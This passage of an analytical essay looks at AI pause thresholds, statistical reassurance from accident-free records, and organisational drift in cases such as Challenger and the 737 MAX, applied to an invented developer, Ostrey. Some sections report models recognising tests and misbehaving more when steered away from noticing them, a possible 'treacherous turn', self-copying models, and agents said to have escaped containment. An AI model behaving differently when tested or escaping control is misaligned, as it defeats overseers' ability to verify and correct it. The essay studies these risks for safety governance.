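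A plan can also be time-inconsistent when nobody is impatient. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated this in 1977 with houses on a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to build there announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, building the defences is the best thing it can do. People foresee this, so they build the houses anyway. Similarly, investors who expect an AI developer not to pause when it reaches its threshold may invest money that makes a pause more expensive.

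Someone who chooses afresh at each step considers only which option is best from that point on. The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier instead defend resolute choice. A resolute person carries out a plan they did well to adopt, even if another action would now suit them better. McClennen and Gauthier argue that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves your concerns, which is not always to pick the best action at each moment.

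Their view has a surprising consequence in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Someone who chooses afresh knows at midnight that they will see no reason to drink by the afternoon, so they cannot sincerely form the intention and don't get the million. A resolute person can form the intention, so they get the money and then drink the toxin. Philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should resist going on, but there is no such agreement that drinking the toxin is rational.

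A pause threshold resembles Kavka's toxin puzzle in that a developer may gain trust as soon as it promises to stop, but gives something up only when it has to stop. Unlike Kavka's drinker, the developer will also want people to believe its next promise. So even a developer that decides afresh has a reason to keep its promise, provided that outsiders can tell whether it has done so.

### Where AI differs from the dial

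The self-torturer can sample the worst setting before he takes any money, but an AI developer cannot try out a model five generations ahead, and nobody has measured the step risk of the next one. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, a difference the self-torturer can't feel may be no loss to him. The difference between a 1% risk and a 3% risk still matters when a developer's tests can't detect it, and the developer then doesn't know which risk it is taking. The self-torturer also starts to ache long before he is in agony, while an AI catastrophe might come without any earlier harm.

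His pain accumulates too, because every turn he has accepted still hurts. But once a developer has survived a risk, that risk is over, apart from any harm that appears late. AI steps are therefore more like the cigarettes than the dial. If a developer estimated the risks and benefits correctly and compared each step with stopping, a series of steps that were each good in expected value would not add up to a bad plan. The developer is much more likely to go too far by misjudging the risk or by comparing each model only with the last.

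Unlike the self-torturer, a developer also gets new information between steps. Quinn's rule lets it revise its threshold when it learns something that the original plan didn't anticipate. One way to apply the rule is to ask whether the board would have chosen a different threshold if it had known the fact at the start. If outside testers try and fail to break Ostrey's new safeguards, that is new information and might justify a change. The board could have predicted before it trained anything that the tenth model would be only 0.1 percentage points riskier than the ninth and that customers would want it, so neither counts as new information. A rival's release is harder to classify, because the board knew that it would have rivals but perhaps not how dangerous their models would be. New information can also show that a threshold was too lax.

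A vaguely worded threshold raises the paradox of the heap again. Ostrey's tenth model, which gets novices through most of the stages but not reliably, is a borderline case under the company's threshold. On Elson's account, the board could reasonably stop there, or a little earlier or later. But the self-torturer suffers if he misjudges where the zone ends, whereas Ostrey profits from each extra model it calls borderline, and much of the danger falls on other people. Suppose novices succeed slightly more often with each model after the tenth. By the time they succeed nine times out of ten, the model has clearly met the condition, but a board that compared each result only with the previous one could still be calling it borderline.

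## How much reassurance does a run without disaster give?

Ostrey's head of product also argues for the tenth model by pointing out that none of the company's nine released models has caused a catastrophe, although its own risk team thought they all carried some danger. That record is real evidence about the tenth. But nine releases, or even twenty, are too few to show whether the company is safe or has just been lucky, even if every release was equally risky. The record is even weaker evidence if the risk varies between releases, if harm can appear late, or if models can recognise the tests they pass.

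### What twenty clean steps can show

Call a step clean if it causes no catastrophe. Suppose that all steps share the same unknown step risk p, that they are independent, and that before the first one we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior. For a given p, the probability that n steps are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over every value of p gives 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the probability that n + 1 steps are all clean is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the probability that the next step is clean after n clean ones, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability that the next step causes the catastrophe is therefore

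1/(n + 2).

After 20 steps without a disaster, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/22 chance, or about 4.5%, of disaster on the next step.

The 95% upper bound is the highest the step risk could be before a clean record became surprising. It is the value of p at which n clean steps would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 14% for 20 clean steps and close to 3/n for long runs.

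Twenty clean steps cannot show that the risk of disaster per step is below 1%. If the risk were exactly 1%, a run of 20 steps would be clean 82% of the time. If it were 0.1%, the run would be clean 98% of the time, so a clean run hardly helps us choose between the two figures. A developer would need 299 clean steps to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on that risk below 1%. NASA flew 24 space shuttle missions without losing a crew before it lost Challenger in 1986.

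Ostrey's board needs to know whether the tenth model's risk is below 1.67%, the break-even risk for that step. The risk team estimated the risk from each of the first nine models at between 0.1% and 0.9%. If those estimates were right, the chance of nine steps without disaster was 96%. If the true risks were ten times as high, the chance was still 63%. The run without disaster therefore favours the team's estimates over the higher ones by only about three to two.

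The uniform prior is an odd place to start, because it puts the average risk of the first step at 50%. Laplace's rule, which uses this prior, is equivalent to starting with an imaginary record of one catastrophe in two steps. A more confident developer might start with one catastrophe in 100 steps, for an initial estimate of 1%. Twenty steps without a catastrophe would then lower the estimate only to 1/120, or about 0.83%, so nearly all of the developer's confidence would come from the prior.

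A clean record is strong evidence against extreme pessimism. If each step carried a 20% risk of disaster, the chance of 20 clean steps would be about 1%, so anyone who claimed a risk that high should change their mind after such a run. Someone who put the risk at 1% per step has little reason to revise their estimate. Someone who expected danger only above a certain level of capability has no reason to revise their view, since they also expected a clean record up to that level.

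Long records are much more informative. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall of the natural risk of human extinction. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, and surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. AI developers have a far shorter record.

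### When the steps are not alike

Laplace's rule gives the first model in a series as much weight as the latest. But developers build each model to do things that earlier ones couldn't, so years of safe use of a chatbot that cannot plan an experiment provide little evidence about the danger of one that can.

One simple correction is to give older steps less weight. Suppose each step counts half as much as the one after it. If the next step has a weight of 1, the most recent step has a weight of ½, the one before that ¼, and so on. A step without disaster that has weight w contributes (1 − p)ʷ to the calculation instead of 1 − p, so the sum of the weights replaces n in Laplace's rule. For 20 steps, the weights sum to almost exactly 1, so the whole record counts as about one trial.

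| Clean steps | Estimate if steps are alike | 95% upper bound if steps are alike | Estimate if each step counts half as much as the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3% | 45.1% | 33.7% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 13.9% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 33.3% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 33.3% |

The estimates in the table start at the uniform prior's 50%. With the discount, they fall to about a third within a few steps and stay there however long the record grows. The developer who started at 1% ends up at 0.99%. In both cases the estimate depends mainly on the prior.

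These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody has measured how much evidence one model's record gives about the next, and halving is probably too steep a discount for a minor update. If each step counted 90% as much as the next, 20 clean steps would be worth about eight trials. Even an endless run would be worth only nine, because any fixed discount limits the total.

A developer that discounts a run without disaster has to base its risk estimate on something else, such as what the next model can do and how well its safeguards work. Discounting the run doesn't imply that the next model is more dangerous. Barkett and colleagues give much the same advice when they suggest treating earlier deployments as precedent rather than proof.

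### Harm that has not surfaced yet

Harm can appear late, so the most recent steps may not count as clean yet. Suppose a company has released a model every six months for ten years, and any harm takes two years to surface. Its four latest models have no result yet, so it has 16 clean steps rather than 20. If the steps are alike, this makes little difference: Laplace's rule puts the chance of harm at the next step at 5.6% instead of 4.5%. But if each step counts half as much as the next, the four missing results are the most informative ones, and the other 16 together count for about a sixteenth of one trial.

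### Tests that models can recognise

Developers also point to clean test results, which they can collect much faster than years of safe use. A test is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about them, such as whether someone was likely to use the output or score it. For a randomly picked pair of one test and one real record, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

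This shows what models can do when asked, and Li and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. They had to assume that the models answered honestly. They also point out that a test could overstate a model's tendency to misbehave, since the model might misbehave because it knows that nothing real is at stake.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers steered the model away from saying that it was being tested, in some cases it became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues on models with published weights, in which adding or removing remarks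 about being tested in the models' reasoning had at most a small effect on their answers. But a model can recognise a test without remarking on it, so this result doesn't settle whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), citing Anthropic, reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

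A clean test record could be much weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes are real. If it believed all 100 independent tests were real, it would pass every one only about 0.6% of the time, so a clean result would be strong evidence against this kind of danger. If it recognised 80 of the tests and behaved well in those, only the other 20 would be useful, and the developer would not know which 20 they were. The model would then pass all 100 about 36% of the time.

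### Safeguards that let the climb continue

A record can also be clean because safeguards stopped small failures that a more capable model would turn into large ones. Suppose an AI system would cause a catastrophe in 10% of steps without safeguards, and the safeguards prevent 95% of them. The step risk is then 0.5%, and the chance of 20 clean steps is 90%. If the safeguards prevent only half of the next model's failures, its step risk is 5%, and the developer would have had no warning of this from the earlier record. A log of the failures the safeguards caught would be more useful than the clean record.

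Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, go much further, arguing that safety measures can make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, so it is kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises. First, a safety failure, which they define as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, will certainly happen. Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be. Third, safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure. Fourth, we shouldn't do something if we expect things to go worse as a result.

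The paper considers three kinds of reply. Optimists say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators want to reduce the harm a failure would cause. Those it calls holists look beyond the first failure, and some of them think that a serious failure would teach us how to prevent others.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can become. They add that safety measures have to work almost perfectly, while carelessness is enough to cause harm. Even if safety keeps pace with danger on average, falling behind temporarily is enough for disaster. Against the holists, they argue that if using chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a bad enough first fall would end all climbing.

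The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the climber is certain to fall. If she might reach the top, the chalk could save her life. The argument also assumes that she keeps climbing for as long as she can. A pause threshold is like a decision to stop at a set height until there is a rope, and chalk does no harm to a climber who will stop there. The danger is that good safeguards produce a clean record, which the developer then uses as a reason to raise the threshold.

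### Does it matter that only survivors can look back?

If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. People will therefore never find such a catastrophe in their records, however dangerous the world is.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, concluded that history should give us "no confidence" in estimates for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They illustrated the problem with a supervolcano. Suppose the probability of an eruption in a given period is P = 0.5, and the probability that humanity survives one is Q = 0.1. Among the histories that leave survivors, the share with an eruption is

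PQ/(1 − P + PQ) = 0.05/0.55 = 1/11.

Survivors who took this 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural hazards, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

Thomas replies that survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and that this exactly cancels the bias. Suppose people have lived through n periods with k eruptions. If each period has an eruption with probability p, and people survive each eruption with probability q, the probability of this history is

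[n!/(k!(n − k)!)] pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏqᵏ.

The last factor, qᵏ, is the same for every value of p, so it doesn't favor any of them. Survivors should estimate p from the number of eruptions, as they would estimate the bias of a coin from the number of heads. If nobody can survive an eruption, k must be 0 and the expression becomes (1 − p)ⁿ, the starting point for Laplace's rule.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a planet with no such danger. Unlike any human, she could have observed humanity's extinction after it happened. But she has the same evidence about the volcano as humans do, so he thinks they should all reach the same estimate.

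The disagreement is over whether survivors should take their own survival for granted. If they do, a clean record was certain whatever the risk, so they learn nothing from it. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues against this view with a game of Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and must play again. If you learned nothing from surviving, you would have no reason to prefer the gun in your hand. But planning to keep the same gun gives you about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one in 1,000 if you plan to switch.

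According to the post, the anthropic shadow can still appear if there are many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history, but that choice of comparison is arbitrary. The roulette case seems to me a good enough reason for a developer to count survival as evidence when making decisions.

A more ordinary kind of selection matters more here. Suppose five companies each take 20 steps with a step risk of 5%, and that a catastrophe at one leaves the others running. The chance that at least one company has a clean record is 89%, so it is a mistake to pick out the company with the best record and then cite that record as proof of its skill. Thomas compares two ways of studying a diet. A researcher who seeks out 100-year-olds who follow it learns little from the fact that none of them died young. A researcher who picks people while they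 are young, and later finds that they all reached 100, has good evidence. Likewise, an insurer should choose which developers to follow before it knows how they turn out.

### When gradual release is a good way to learn

Many people in the industry defend releasing models gradually, a policy known as iterative deployment. The developer releases a model, watches for harm, fixes what it finds and withdraws the model if it has to. Users try things that no tester thought of, and because the use is real, it matters much less whether models can recognise tests. Safety researchers can also study real systems instead of guessing about future ones. If a model does cause visible harm, the public may become more willing to support a pause.

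These advantages are substantial, and tracking limited harms adds to them. Suppose that visible but limited harms are ten times as common as catastrophes. If 20 steps pass without a limited harm, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one is about 14% per step, so the bound for a catastrophe is about 1.4%. The developer learns about as much as it would from 200 steps without a catastrophe. This works only if the ratio is right and stays the same as models improve.

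The developer must also count the harms it sees. For k failures in n steps, Laplace's rule estimates the failure rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2). Two limited harms in 20 steps would put the rate of limited harms at 13.6% and the step risk at about 1.4%, three times the estimate from a clean record. OpenAI's record is not clean, because its agents escaped containment in July 2026.

Iterative deployment is a sound way to learn under three conditions. One is that each step is small enough for experience with one model to carry over to the next. A modest increase in computing power might not be that small a step. People who expect sudden jumps point to humans and chimpanzees, whose brains differ much less than their achievements do. If a jump like that is possible, the previous model's record should be treated as weak evidence about the next one.

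For a run without disaster to be reassuring, harms also have to be visible while they are still limited. Fraud by customers will usually produce complaints, but a model heading for what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn" would appear to behave well until the catastrophe.

Finally, the developer has to be able to undo the release. It can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove what users have already learned from it. And if the model has copied itself elsewhere, the developer may not be able to switch off the copies.

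A customer-service model that sometimes gives wrong refunds meets all three conditions, and its developer can reasonably learn by releasing it. Ostrey's tenth model may not meet any of them. The ninth model's record gives little evidence about a new ability to guide novices through most stages of making a pathogen. A user could work for months without anyone noticing, and Ostrey couldn't take back the instructions once it found out.

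## How have organisations facing other hazards treated small warnings?

Before the Challenger accident in January 1986, at least 14 of the space shuttle's 24 flights came back with signs that hot gas had reached the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the seals. NASA and its contractor measured the damage and continued the flights.

### How NASA's limit moved

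Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. The joints were designed to close under pressure, but in a 1977 test they opened, which could stop the backup from sealing. According to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, an engineer at Marshall described leaving the design unchanged as "unacceptable". Thiokol disagreed, and the design was not changed.

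In December 1982 Marshall accepted that it could not rely on the backup ring. NASA's rules required a backup, so managers signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch, after which the damage got worse.

| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a main ring, 0.053 inches deep | Nobody raised it at the review for the next flight |
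| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Acceptable, because they calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Gas past the main rings in the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, and the first heat damage to a backup ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A main ring that had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and an eroded backup ring | Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight |

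Within a few years, the standard went from allowing no hot gas to touch the rings to accepting any erosion below a calculated maximum. When one ring lost nearly twice that maximum, managers blamed an inadequate leak test and decided to run the test at higher pressure. But the test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and hot gas came through the holes. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Both organisations knew that the test could cause erosion, but they wanted to be sure that it tested the seal.

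The physicist Richard Feynman attacked the claim that the rings had a safety margin in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

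Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25, and he thought 1 in 50 was a fair figure for mature rockets. Twenty-four flights without a lost crew could not show which estimate was right, for the reasons given in the last section. The damaged seals were better evidence because, as Feynman pointed out, a system with a substantial risk will usually show troubles and near failures before it fails.

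### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of 28 January was about 26°F. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended by teleconference that NASA not launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. He said NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

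Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly had seen the worst soot after the coldest flight, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. Another participant noted that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later Thiokol recommended launching.

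Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. But that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". This reversal of the burden of proof is probably the most useful part of the story for anyone judging a pause threshold. The engineers had good grounds for worry but could not prove that the launch would fail. Under the usual rule, their doubts would have stopped it.

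They also had stronger evidence than they presented. The managers compared only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

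NASA did respect another limit that week. On 27 January it called off the launch because of high crosswinds. That night, Mulloy told a senior manager that the weather where ships would recover the boosters was outside the launch criteria. This limit was only advisory, and the manager decided to go ahead. There was no launch limit for the temperature of the joints, so the engineers had to argue for one. The contrast suggests that limits work better when they are firm and already in place, but the delays involved also differed. Waiting for the wind to drop took a day, while a 53°F limit might have meant waiting months.

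All three ways of getting past a threshold described in the first section appear here. NASA and Thiokol rewrote the limit on erosion. They also judged that a limit did not apply. When a Thiokol manager argued that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F, Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. Mulloy also waived the launch constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's, though he did so openly within his own office.

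Most of the people above him did not know. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts, including the engineers' continuing opposition. The Commission also reported that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. Five days before the launch, an entry in Marshall's tracking system marked the seal problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error. A Thiokol engineer had asked for the closure while his colleagues were still looking for a solution, and he told the Commission he did so because he was asked to.

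### Mistake or misconduct?

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) reports that NASA managers had followed the agency's own rules in each of the three most controversial violations that the Commission alleged in the Challenger case. She had picked Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct, assuming that managers broke the rules to keep to a schedule. When she discovered in the thirteenth month of her research that they had not broken the rules in these cases, she started again, working from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

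Vaughan concluded that the accident came from mistake rather than misconduct. In her account, the people making the decisions had come to see as normal what outsiders saw as deviance after the accident, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Her account conflicts in places with the Commission's. The Commission said, for instance, that Marshall broke NASA's rules by not reporting the 1985 launch constraint to more senior managers.

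Vaughan's version is more worrying for a safety framework. If managers had knowingly broken the rules, closer supervision might have caught them. But the rules allowed waivers, and an auditor who checked only whether someone had signed each waiver would have passed many of the decisions that led to the accident.

NASA continued to discount small warnings after the Challenger disaster. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that in 2003 foam from the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia struck its wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Vaughan found the same gradual slide before both accidents, with technical experts treating departures from expected performance as normal for years.

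### Software that grew by stages

While NASA came to tolerate more damage to much the same hardware, Boeing changed the product itself. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing developed the 737 MAX from its existing 737 after its rival Airbus announced a more competitive aircraft. Modifying the 737 was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and airlines could avoid costly simulator training for their pilots.

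The new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. At first it would act only in rare situations, with the nose pitched steeply upward. During development Boeing gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor. Boeing judged each change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed.

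MCAS resembles a series of AI models more closely than the O-rings do, because each version could do more than the last. A reviewer who assessed only the latest change could miss that the original safety case had covered a much weaker system. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was poorly placed to notice this. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on its behalf, and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers.

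Two theorists offer general accounts of why this happens. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictured an organisation's daily work as moving within a space that has boundaries. Pressure to cut costs pushes the work away from the boundary of financial failure, and people's wish to save effort pushes it away from the boundary of unbearable workload. Both tend to push it towards the boundary of safe operation, and people may not know where that boundary is until they cross it. Sidney Dekker, whose work Barkett and colleagues draw on, adds that each small adaptation makes the next one easier to rationalise. In both accounts, an organisation can reach a dangerous level of risk without anyone choosing it. Rasmussen's account also implies that an organisation will drift unless something counteracts these pressures, so a company needs to do more than avoid reckless decisions.

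### What a lucky escape teaches people

These accounts leave open whether individuals become bolder after a near miss or whether organisations only give that impression in hindsight. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in experiments published in 2008. In one, participants rated the manager of a space mission that had escaped failure by luck much as they rated the manager of a mission that had simply succeeded. In another, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on in threatening weather. Those who knew of earlier lucky escapes were more likely to drive on and saw the situation as less dangerous.

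A participant who wrecks an imaginary rover loses nothing, so we cannot infer from the experiments how a company's board would behave. But they do make one explanation of Challenger more plausible, which is that people can treat a near miss as a success even without pressure from a schedule or a superior. A developer that removed all commercial pressure from its safety team might therefore still see its standards slip.

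### Four mechanisms, applied to AI

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues applied this research to AI developers. They take four mechanisms from the literature on organisational failure and illustrate them with Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. In AI, this pressure has been traced to competition between a handful of companies and to rivalry between the United States and China. An evaluation that might delay a release threatens a company's position.

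The second mechanism is false assurance from prior success. NASA took reassurance from missions that returned safely. AI developers, they argue, take it from benchmark scores and from earlier releases that caused no visible disaster, although models have often done well on tests while behaving badly in ways the tests did not measure.

Structural secrecy occurs when the ordinary division of work keeps a warning from the people who could act on it. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small anomalies without reporting or analysing them. In an AI company, safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information and incentives. Testers may document a dangerous flaw but have no power over the release.

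Finally, independent oversight weakens. Barkett and colleagues think that, of the four, this has perhaps gone furthest in AI, because developers write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. They compare this to Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX. The expertise needed to check a model also comes mainly from building one, so outsiders fall further behind each year.

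The comparison with AI holds better in some respects than in others. Developers' self-assessment is publicly documented, and few people would dispute that they face commercial pressure. The case for structural secrecy draws on accounts from departing employees, who may not be typical. "Erosion" also seems the wrong word for oversight that was never strong. The FAA had independence to lose, whereas AI developers have mostly set their own limits from the start. A more basic difference is that NASA had a clear norm, that no hot gas should reach the seals, and anyone could measure departures from it with a ruler. Barkett and colleagues concede that in AI it is often unclear whether a model's behaviour is an anomaly.

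They also accept that their evidence would look much the same if developers were learning rather than drifting, and propose a way to tell the two apart. Researchers could collect every revision of the companies' safety frameworks and compare their dates with those of other events. Revisions that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, while those that loosen the rules after a competitor's move would suggest drift. This is a good test, but they have not yet carried it out, and a competitor's release can also bring real information about risk.

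### How often does drift end in disaster?

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators had done that because the cases were disasters. Such cases can show how drift works, as the paper says, but not how often it ends badly. Suppose that 90% of organisations tolerate small departures from their safety rules, and that doing so does not affect their accident rate. An investigator who picked three disasters at random would still find drift in all three 73% of the time.

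Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies, covering oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, that found signs of normalised deviance in every industry. If it is that common, most organisations that show it in a given year presumably have no catastrophe that year. Finding it at an AI company would then be weak evidence that disaster is near.

Feynman's appendix also describes a case on the shuttle in which safety standards drifted without causing a disaster. The main engines' turbine blades were cracking. NASA had apparently started from an FAA rule that, to certify an engine for a given time, two sample engines must run for twice that time without failure. After cracks appeared, the earliest at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds rather than half that. Some officials also argued that a cracked blade was not a failure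 unless it broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman thought this closely resembled what had happened with the O-rings, although all three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

The case against the O-ring decisions doesn't depend on how often drift ends in disaster. Investigators traced the accident to the same part whose damage NASA had been tolerating, and the flight data indicated which condition made the damage worse. The narrow lesson that carries over best to AI is therefore that a developer should worry most when it keeps seeing a failure it had ruled out in its safety case, cannot explain it, and responds by widening the range it calls acceptable.

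### Organisations that held their limits

By contrast, the FAA counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure, which kept the time between a crack and a break as an extra margin. In 1986 it was considering whether to let manufacturers use some of that time, but only with careful analysis, well-tested materials and conditions within existing experience. It was willing to change the limit, but it put the burden of proof on those who wanted the change. Three decades later it let Boeing do much of its own certification, so an organisation that holds one limit won't necessarily hold others.

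Researchers have also studied organisations with long safety records, among them air traffic control and aircraft carriers. After three books about how things go wrong, Vaughan (2023), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, treats air traffic control as her negative case, a system that mostly gets it right. In Columbia News' *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers*, she explains that controllers learn to recognise anomalies early and fix them before they grow. Vaughan (2023) also studied how controllers coped with a staff shortage and new automation at the same time.

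Organisations studied for their safe records may owe those records partly to luck or to an easier task. But air traffic control clearly differs from NASA's shuttle programme in some ways. Controllers must keep aircraft a prescribed distance apart, and that distance does not shrink because two aircraft once passed closer and landed safely. They also handle so many flights that they often see mistakes while there is still time to correct them. The shuttle flew a few times a year, and inspectors could examine its seals only after a flight. AI developers test their models far more often than the shuttle flew, but they have no agreed measure, like the distance between two aircraft, of how close a model has come to causing a catastrophe.

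## How does risk add up when several parties each take small steps?

AI developers have no agreed measure of danger, so they often judge a new model by its marginal risk, the amount of risk it adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls this approach generally sensible because the total risk of a rare catastrophe is so hard to estimate. But the choice of baseline causes problems, especially when several developers use one another as the baseline.

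### One model, four baselines

Suppose a rival of Ostrey, our invented company, already sells a model with a 1.1% risk of causing a catastrophe. Ostrey's tenth model has a risk of 1%.

| Baseline | Risk of the baseline | What the tenth model appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 1 percentage point |
| An earlier year, when Ostrey had only its first model | 0.1% | 0.9 points |
| Ostrey's ninth model | 0.9% | 0.1 points |
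| The rival's model | 1.1% | Nothing |

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' policies and found that they do not consistently specify whether their baseline includes models already on the market. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a baseline that includes current AI may or may not also include the company's own systems.

Subtracting one model's risk from another's also doesn't measure how much more dangerous the world becomes. If the danger is a terrorist who will use whichever model helps most, Ostrey's model may add almost nothing to the danger from the rival's. If the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, the world now has two models that might escape. If those risks are independent, their combined risk is about 2.1%, so Ostrey has nearly doubled the danger even though the last row of the table shows no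 added risk.

### What the developers' clauses allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The evidence is weak for Amazon, which compares its models with "publicly available research or existing tools" and may not mean other models. Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model", so two equally dangerous models could each fall outside the definition because the other exists.

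OpenAI set out its clause in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself. It may do so only if it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". It must also share information to support that last claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after the framework was published.

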